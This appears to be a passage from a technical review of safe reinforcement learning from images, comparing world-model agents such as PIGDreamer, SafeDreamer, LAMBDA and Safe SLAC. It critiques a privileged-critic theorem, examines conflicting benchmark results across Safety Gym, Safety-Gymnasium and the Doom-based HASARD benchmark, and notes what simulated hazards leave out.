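| Scaffolder | 3.38 | 4.67 | 69% |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 28% |

PIGDreamer's reward was 136% higher than SafeDreamer's, and its training took 28% longer. Nearly two thirds of the gain in reward came from one task, in which the ant has to avoid eight hazards. Reward on that task rose from 2.5 to 14.2. The privileged information did not improve safety here. The average cost did not fall, and with the humanoid both agents had a cost of more than 10 per episode.

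The other three agents did worse than SafeDreamer even though they had more information during training. Distillation did worst, as one would expect from the imitation gap. It had less than a quarter of SafeDreamer's reward and almost three times its cost, and it exceeded the cost limit on all five Safety Gymnasium tasks.

An ablation of PIGDreamer on Safety Gymnasium removed the alignment between s⁻ and s* but kept the privileged critics. The agent was then only marginally better than one with no privileged information, so most of the gain came from the aligned latent state. In Scaffolder, the most important component varied by task. It was exploration for picking up a block by touch, the critic for turning a cube without seeing it, and the latent state for turning a cube seen through a camera. PIGDreamer's tasks resemble the camera task, since images reveal at least part of the privileged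 information.

### Does ordinary training underestimate risk?

Huang, Wang and colleagues motivate the privileged critics with a theorem. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return of an agent that always sees the state. They average it over the belief b,

V_asym(b) = Σₛ b(s) V*(s),

and prove that V_asym(b) ≥ V_sym(b), where V_sym(b) is the highest return of an agent that has only its observations. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, the essential step is

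Σₛ b(s) maxₐ Q(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

The left side allows a different action for each state, while the right side requires one action for all of them.

The inequality is correct but already known. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the same formula as a quick upper bound on the reward an agent can get when the state is hidden from it, and *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) analyses a family of such bounds. Huang, Wang and colleagues conclude from the inequality that privileged information in training leads to better policies. That does not follow, because V_asym is the value of an agent that sees the state during deployment as well as training.

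A guessing game from Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, shows how far apart the two values can be. The agent is in one of two equally likely states and earns 1 for guessing which. It can also wait, which tells it nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value depends on when the agent gets to see the state:

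| When the agent sees the state | Value |
|---|---|
| Immediately (V_asym) | 1.00 |
| From the next step onward | 0.95 |
| With a delay of one step | 0.76 |
| With a delay of two steps | 0.61 |
| Never (V_sym) | 0.50 |

No training method can raise the last figure, since the agent has no information to base its guess on. Relying on the higher figures can even do harm. If the agent always expects to see the state from the next step onward, it will rate waiting above guessing at every step, so it would wait forever and earn nothing.

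The group also applies the inequality to cost. Expected cost comes out lower without privileged information, they argue, so ordinary training tends to underestimate risk. But their definition of long-term cost contains the same maximum over actions as the definition of reward. It therefore describes an agent that tries to cause as much harm as possible. Suppose an obstacle is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a robot has to pass on one side:

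| What the robot does | Expected cost if it sees the obstacle | Expected cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to hit the obstacle | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tries to avoid it | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always passes on the left | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The theorem covers the first row. For a robot that avoids harm, the maximum becomes a minimum and the inequality reverses. A safety critic corresponds to the third row, because it estimates the cost of the current policy, whatever that policy is. In that row, the privileged estimates are 1 or 0 depending on where the obstacle is, and they average to 0.5, which is also what a correct critic without privileged information would estimate. A critic without privileged information may still underestimate risk because it has learned badly, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

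The ablation also suggests that the theorem does not explain PIGDreamer's success, since the privileged critics contributed little. Lambrechts and colleagues write that there is still no detailed theoretical explanation of why asymmetric world models help.

### Why a critic needs the history as well as the state

Unlike the critic in the theorem, PIGDreamer's actual critics receive the policy's own latent state along with the privileged one. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, explain why this helps. The state determines how the environment will behave, but the policy acts on its history, so a critic that receives only the state cannot predict what the agent will do next. They prove that the value of a state alone is generally not well defined for a policy with memory, and that where it is defined, it is generally biased.

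The bias can hide danger. Take a robot that drives fast after a "clear" reading and slowly after an "obstacle" reading. When there is an obstacle, the camera misses it 10% of the time, so a state-only critic assigns that state an expected cost of 0.1. Averaging over the belief gives:

| Camera reading | True expected cost | State-only critic | Critic with history and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 0.027 | 0.0027 | 0.027 |
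| "Obstacle" | 0 | 0.069 | 0 |

After a "clear" reading, the state-only critic underestimates the risk tenfold. A critic given both the state and the reading assigns a cost of 1 when the reading is "clear" but there is an obstacle, so its average is correct. Baisero and Amato prove that the average is correct for any fixed policy and that the resulting policy gradient is unbiased.

The comparison covered eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. In two of them, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork leads to heaven and which to hell. Only the critic with both history and state enabled the agent to solve these two tasks, because it could assign a higher value to standing at the fork after the visit than before it. The state-only critic was competitive on just one task.

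Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps because it is a ready-made summary, which the critic would otherwise have to extract from a long history. They doubt that it helps by adding information, since the policy gradient requires only the value of the history, and the history contains all the information needed to estimate that value. If they are right, a privileged critic makes learning easier but doesn't raise the limit on what the policy can achieve.

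*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof from the full state to any signal that depends on it, such as a single extra sensor. The researchers also found that more information is not always better. In one synthetic problem, the state had five features. The agent saw two, and the reward depended almost entirely on two others. Giving the critic those four features improved total reward over training by 16%, compared with 12% for all five. This gap is well within the variation across the ten runs, but it suggests that the critic needed only the relevant features. In a memory game with a large state, the critic with the full state struggled to learn, probably because so much of the state was irrelevant.

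Ebi and colleagues choose a signal by testing whether it improves predictions of future reward made from the history alone. They did not study safety constraints, and a designer training a safety critic would have to run the same test on future cost. The position of a vase, for example, may be almost useless for predicting reward, so a designer who tested only on reward could discard information that the safety critic needs.

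## Do the published results agree with one another?

Safe SLAC is competitive in the paper that introduced it and weak in two later ones. LAMBDA stayed within its cost limit on all six tasks in its own paper, but exceeded the limit when another group ran it. Differences in the papers' cost limits, benchmark versions and settings explain much of the conflict.

### Four papers, four set-ups

| | LAMBDA | Safe SLAC | SafeDreamer | PIGDreamer |
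|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Safety Gym, six tasks | Safety Gym, six tasks | Safety-Gymnasium, five tasks | Safety-Gymnasium, five tasks |
| View | Front | Front | Front and rear | One onboard camera |
| Cost limit | 25 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Steps per chosen action | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Environment steps | 1 or 2 million | 2 million on PointGoal2 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Runs per task | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
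| Test episodes per evaluation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost during training | Reported for every task | Not reported | Listed among the measures | Not reported |

The fourth row shows how many steps the robot repeats each chosen action before it gets a new image. This is two steps in the first two papers and four in the others, so in a 1,000-step episode the robot makes 500 decisions in the first two papers and 250 in the others.

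LAMBDA and Safe SLAC were tested on the same benchmark with the same limit, but the published comparison is indirect because Hogewind and colleagues took LAMBDA's scores from its paper instead of rerunning it. They found that Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. It also earned more on PointGoal2, but only with twice as many training steps.

### What happened at a limit of 2

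Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC for their SafeDreamer paper. Safe SLAC's cost fell and then levelled off, which they attribute to an inaccurate world model. Huang, Wang and colleagues ran both methods again for the PIGDreamer paper. LAMBDA earned about as much reward as PIGDreamer overall, but it broke the cost limit and learned no useful policy for PointButton1. Safe SLAC did worse, committing considerable violations and failing outright on PointPush1 and RacecarGoal1.

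For LAMBDA, the stricter limit could account for the whole reversal. In the original tests by As and colleagues, its average costs ranged from 9.1 to 23.1, which met the limit of 25 but would have exceeded a limit of 2. An agent that can stay under 25 may still be unable to get close to zero. Neither rerun included a limit of 25, so the reruns don't separate the effect of the stricter limit from the effects of the other changes.

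Tuning is another likely cause. The reruns kept most of the older methods' settings, although the limit, the benchmark and the number of steps per action were new. For other safety tasks, As and colleagues recommend first tuning the initial multiplier and the penalty, then the safety critic's discount factor. Both reruns left all of these at their original values. The discount factor is 0.995 per decision, so a cost 200 decisions away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Those 200 decisions cover 400 steps if each action lasts two steps and 800 if it lasts four, so keeping the same discount factor doubled the safety critic's horizon in steps. Huang and colleagues did find that the change to four steps helped LAMBDA as well as their own agent, but they don't say that it helped Safe SLAC.

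Safe SLAC also has two published learning rates for its multiplier, and both reruns used the higher one, 2 × 10⁻⁴. If Hogewind and colleagues used the lower one, the reruns' rate was 100 times theirs. That could have made the multiplier unstable, which can hurt both reward and safety, since Hogewind and colleagues found the update stable only when the rate was low enough. Without instability, the higher rate would be an odd explanation for too many violations, because a multiplier that updates faster should make an unsafe agent cautious sooner.

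SafeDreamer's settings also changed when Huang, Wang and colleagues compared it with a newer method. Its PID controller originally had a proportional coefficient of 0.1 and an integral coefficient of 0.01. The settings they list for it swap these values and raise the cap on the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.75.

With three or five runs per task, chance can also change the scores considerably. The PIGDreamer paper gives two quite different sets of costs for the same agent and tasks. A third table, from the test of Scaffolder's rollout procedure, covers two of those tasks and gives costs of 0.43 on CarGoal1 and 0.83 on RacecarGoal1. These are close to the lower set, so the higher set looks like the exception. But a reader who saw only the higher set would conclude that PIGDreamer exceeds its limit on three of the four tasks.

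The PIGDreamer reruns support one result from the Safe SLAC paper, that Safe SLAC trains faster than LAMBDA. Hogewind and colleagues reported that it took 77% of LAMBDA's training time on PointGoal1. In the reruns, it averaged 22.2 hours over five tasks, 68% of LAMBDA's 32.9 hours, and LAMBDA was faster only on PointButton1. (The PIGDreamer paper gives Safe SLAC's average as 17.7 hours, which does not match its own figures for the five tasks.)

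### The same algorithm in different code

Such reversals also happen without cameras or world models. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, introduced the successor to Safety Gym together with a library of 16 algorithms. They compared their versions of four algorithms with older code, using a limit of 25 and sensor readings as input. The table shows three of the algorithms on PointGoal1. Reward is a share of what PPO earns without a limit, and a cost above 1 breaks the limit:

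| Algorithm | Code | Reward | Cost as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | OpenAI's original | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| | Ji and colleagues | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| CPO | OpenAI's original | 0.81 | 1.99 |
| | Another public library | 0.28 | 2.05 |
| | Ji and colleagues | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | OpenAI's original | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| | Another public library | 0.33 | 0.72 |
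| | Ji and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.91 |

TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO. In the first pair of rows, only one of the two versions of the algorithm is safe. World-model agents have many more parts and settings than PPO, so two versions of LAMBDA or Safe SLAC can differ in more ways.

### The same task in a different benchmark

Safety-Gymnasium kept the names of the Safety Gym tasks, but the tasks are not identical. Ji and colleagues replaced a physics-engine interface that had not been updated since 2021, added robots such as a race car, and improved the visual tasks. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which tended to oscillate too much as they moved.

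How much this matters for the scores is visible from PPO, which both benchmarks use as a reference. The figures for Safety Gym follow from LAMBDA's scores, which As and colleagues give both in raw form and as a multiple of PPO's:

| Task | PPO's reward in Safety Gym | PPO's reward in Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 17.5 | 26.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 14.7 | 26.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 13.0 | 32.6 |
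| PointButton1 | 18.7 | 26.1 |
| PointPush1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 | 43.1 |

Some of the difference may come from the code or the length of training. Whatever the cause, raw rewards from the two benchmarks are not comparable. LAMBDA's reward of 18.8 on PointGoal1 is 108% of PPO's in Safety Gym, but would be 72% of PPO's in Safety-Gymnasium.

### The box that blocks the camera

The papers disagree most on PointPush1. In this task, the robot has to find a box and push it to a goal, and a new goal appears after each success. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Push*, one part of the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the box, and another to how much closer the box has come to the goal. The robot also earns a bonus each time the box reaches the goal. It incurs a cost if it enters either of two hazards. This level also has a pillar in the way, but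 touching it incurs no cost.

LAMBDA earned 0.3 on the Safety Gym version of the box-pushing task, which means it barely moved the box towards the goal. Safe SLAC was safe but also made little progress. Both groups blamed hidden state, because the box fills the camera's view while the robot pushes it. Hogewind and colleagues pointed out that agents with lidar, which passes through the box, earned much more.

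That comparison is weaker than it sounds. LAMBDA's published scores imply the following rewards for the agents with lidar:

| Agent | Reward on PointPush1 in Safety Gym |
|---|---|
| CPO | 2.5 |
| PPO, no cost limit | 1.5 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 1.1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.3 |
| LAMBDA, from images | 0.3 |

One of the agents with lidar did no better than LAMBDA, and all of them did badly by later standards. In Safety-Gymnasium, PIGDreamer earned a reward of 15.6 or 17.1 from images, depending on the table, with a cost of about 1 or less. SafeDreamer also had almost no cost, and it matched the reward of an agent without a cost limit. PPO earns less in Safety-Gymnasium than in Safety Gym, so the new version does not simply give higher rewards. Ji and colleagues tested nine algorithms in the new version with lidar, and the agents' rewards ranged from 0.3 to 4.4.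 These agents hardly learned to push the box, even though lidar detects everything that the box hides from a camera.

So besides coping with a blocked view, the robot has to discover a good way to push the box. SafeDreamer's learned policy found the trick of wedging the robot's head into the gap in the box, but its online planners rarely did. The planners had the same cameras as the policy, so their difficulty was in searching for good actions.

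One good experiment still supports the earlier diagnosis, in which LAMBDA solved the task once the box was partly transparent. The blocked view was enough to cause that agent's failure in that environment. But the later results rule out the broader claim that no agent can learn the task from images while the box is solid.

Several changes could have made the solid box manageable. SafeDreamer's rear camera may help the robot keep track of its position, although it cannot show the goal through the box. SafeDreamer also has a newer world model than LAMBDA, and the Point robot is steadier in Safety-Gymnasium. The environment may matter more than the agent, because LAMBDA seems to have learned PointPush1 when Huang, Wang and colleagues reran it. They name only Safe SLAC as failing on the task and describe LAMBDA's reward as similar to PIGDreamer's. Testing LAMBDA and SafeDreamer in both versions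 of the environment, each with and without the rear camera, would show which change made the difference.

### HASARD: a test built on Doom

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, offer a benchmark that differs much more from Safety Gym. It is based on the video game Doom, and its agents see the world in first person, in colour images of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. An episode lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of play. There are six tasks:

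| Task | What earns reward | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons to the starting zone | Carrying more than the capacity |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up poison |
| Collateral Damage | Hitting distant moving targets with rockets | Harming neutral bystanders |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items on platforms | Standing on lava |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending into a cave | Damage from falls |
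| Detonator's Dilemma | Shooting explosive barrels | Harming bystanders or oneself |

Each task has three levels, and the higher levels add new difficulties as well as making the old ones stricter. In Armament Burden, for example, the agent can see the whole map at level 1. Level 2 adds obstacles that hide the weapons and the delivery zone, and level 3 adds worthless decoys and acid pits.

Tomilin and colleagues chose the cost budgets by experiment, to be demanding but leave some room for error. The budget is adjustable, and in some versions any violation has immediate consequences. The constrained agents mostly settle at a cost of about 50 on three tasks and about 5 on the other three, which indicates the size of the default budgets.

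They tested PPO and five safe variants of it, with five runs of 500 million steps for each task and level. Each cell of the table gives reward and then cost, for two tasks on which the agents settle at a cost of about 5:

| Method | Remedy Rush, level 1 | Remedy Rush, level 3 | Collateral Damage, level 1 | Collateral Damage, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 50.8 / 52.4 | 53.2 / 68.3 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 34.9 / 84.4 |
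| Cost subtracted from reward | 28.2 / 6.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 3.9 / 1.4 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 36.4 / 5.3 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 12.2 / 5.3 |
| PID Lagrangian | 38.2 / 4.9 | 13.5 / 5.1 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 14.5 / 5.0 |
| Sauté PPO, which augments the state | 20.5 / 9.2 | 1.2 / 3.5 | 26.1 / 7.1 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| P3O, with off-policy corrections | 37.9 / 4.8 | 14.3 / 4.2 | 46.5 / 6.0 | 13.6 / 4.1 |

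The second row illustrates the old complaint about penalties. At level 1 of Collateral Damage, the penalty was far too weak, and the agent incurred nearly five times the cost of the PID agent. At level 3 of Remedy Rush, it was so strong that the agent collected almost nothing.

In Remedy Rush, the PID agent earned 75% of PPO's reward at level 1 but only 25% at level 3. Part of this drop reflects a failure to learn rather than reward that must be given up for safety. When Tomilin and colleagues trained the PID agent for 100 million steps on each level in turn, it earned a reward of 18.8 at level 3 with a cost of 4.9. When trained on level 3 alone, it earned 6.7 after the same total of 300 million steps and only 13.5 after 500 million. A better policy within the cost budget therefore existed, but the agent did not find it without practising on easier levels.

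Reward and safety do not always conflict. At level 3 of Armament Burden, PPO had a cost of 118 and a reward of 2.0, while the PID agent had a cost of 34 and a reward of 2.8. An overloaded agent moves slowly, so carrying too much can also reduce its reward.

Tomilin and colleagues consider the PID version the most effective overall in Doom, but this fits poorly with other results. Ji and colleagues report that PID control reduced oscillation and made strongly unsafe episodes less frequent during training. But in their final results for 20 navigation tasks, the PID agent was over the limit on 11, compared with six for the plain Lagrange multiplier. Spoor and colleagues found no method that was consistently best. The ranking seems to depend on the task and the settings, so success in Doom is not a good reason to expect PID control to perform best elsewhere.

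HASARD also provides evidence that perception limits these agents. When each type of object had its own fixed colour in the image, the PID agent earned 21% more reward at level 2 of Armament Burden, with a similar safety cost. Adding a depth reading to every pixel raised PPO's reward by 34% at level 2 of Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to judge how far it is about to fall.

None of the six methods has a world model, so these experiments cannot show whether LAMBDA, Safe SLAC or SafeDreamer would do better. Computing time is one obstacle to testing them. A HASARD run takes about two hours because the simulation is very fast and PPO needs little computation to train. LAMBDA needed about 18 hours for one million steps in Safety Gym, and at that rate 500 million steps would take more than a year. World-model agents learn from far fewer steps, and a fair comparison would have to account for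 that, for instance by giving every method the same computing time.

### What the simulated hazards leave out

In Safety Gym, touching a vase counts the same toward the safety limit however hard the robot hits it. HASARD's scoring is more graded, since a longer fall counts more than a short one and harming two bystanders counts more than harming one. But its physics are crude and most of its actions are simple button presses, so an agent trained there learns little about controlling a real machine.

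More realistic scenery does not necessarily make a problem more realistic. Safety-Gymnasium's *Building Push* moves the box-pushing task to a construction site, with fuel drums and areas that are off limits. The first level has two forbidden areas and one drum, matching the two hazards and one pillar in the plain version. The second level has four of each, as in the plain version. The images contain more for an encoder to represent, but the layout of the problem is the same.

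All these tasks also give the agent help that a robot in a home or factory may not get. The simulator reports every violation, so the agent never has to detect one itself. Test episodes contain the same kinds of hazard as training. Damage such as a broken vase is undone before the next episode, but real damage can be permanent. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks leave out safety requirements that arise when people and machines work together. Gremlins move, but they do not step back from an approaching robot, reach across its path or expect it to give way, as a person might.
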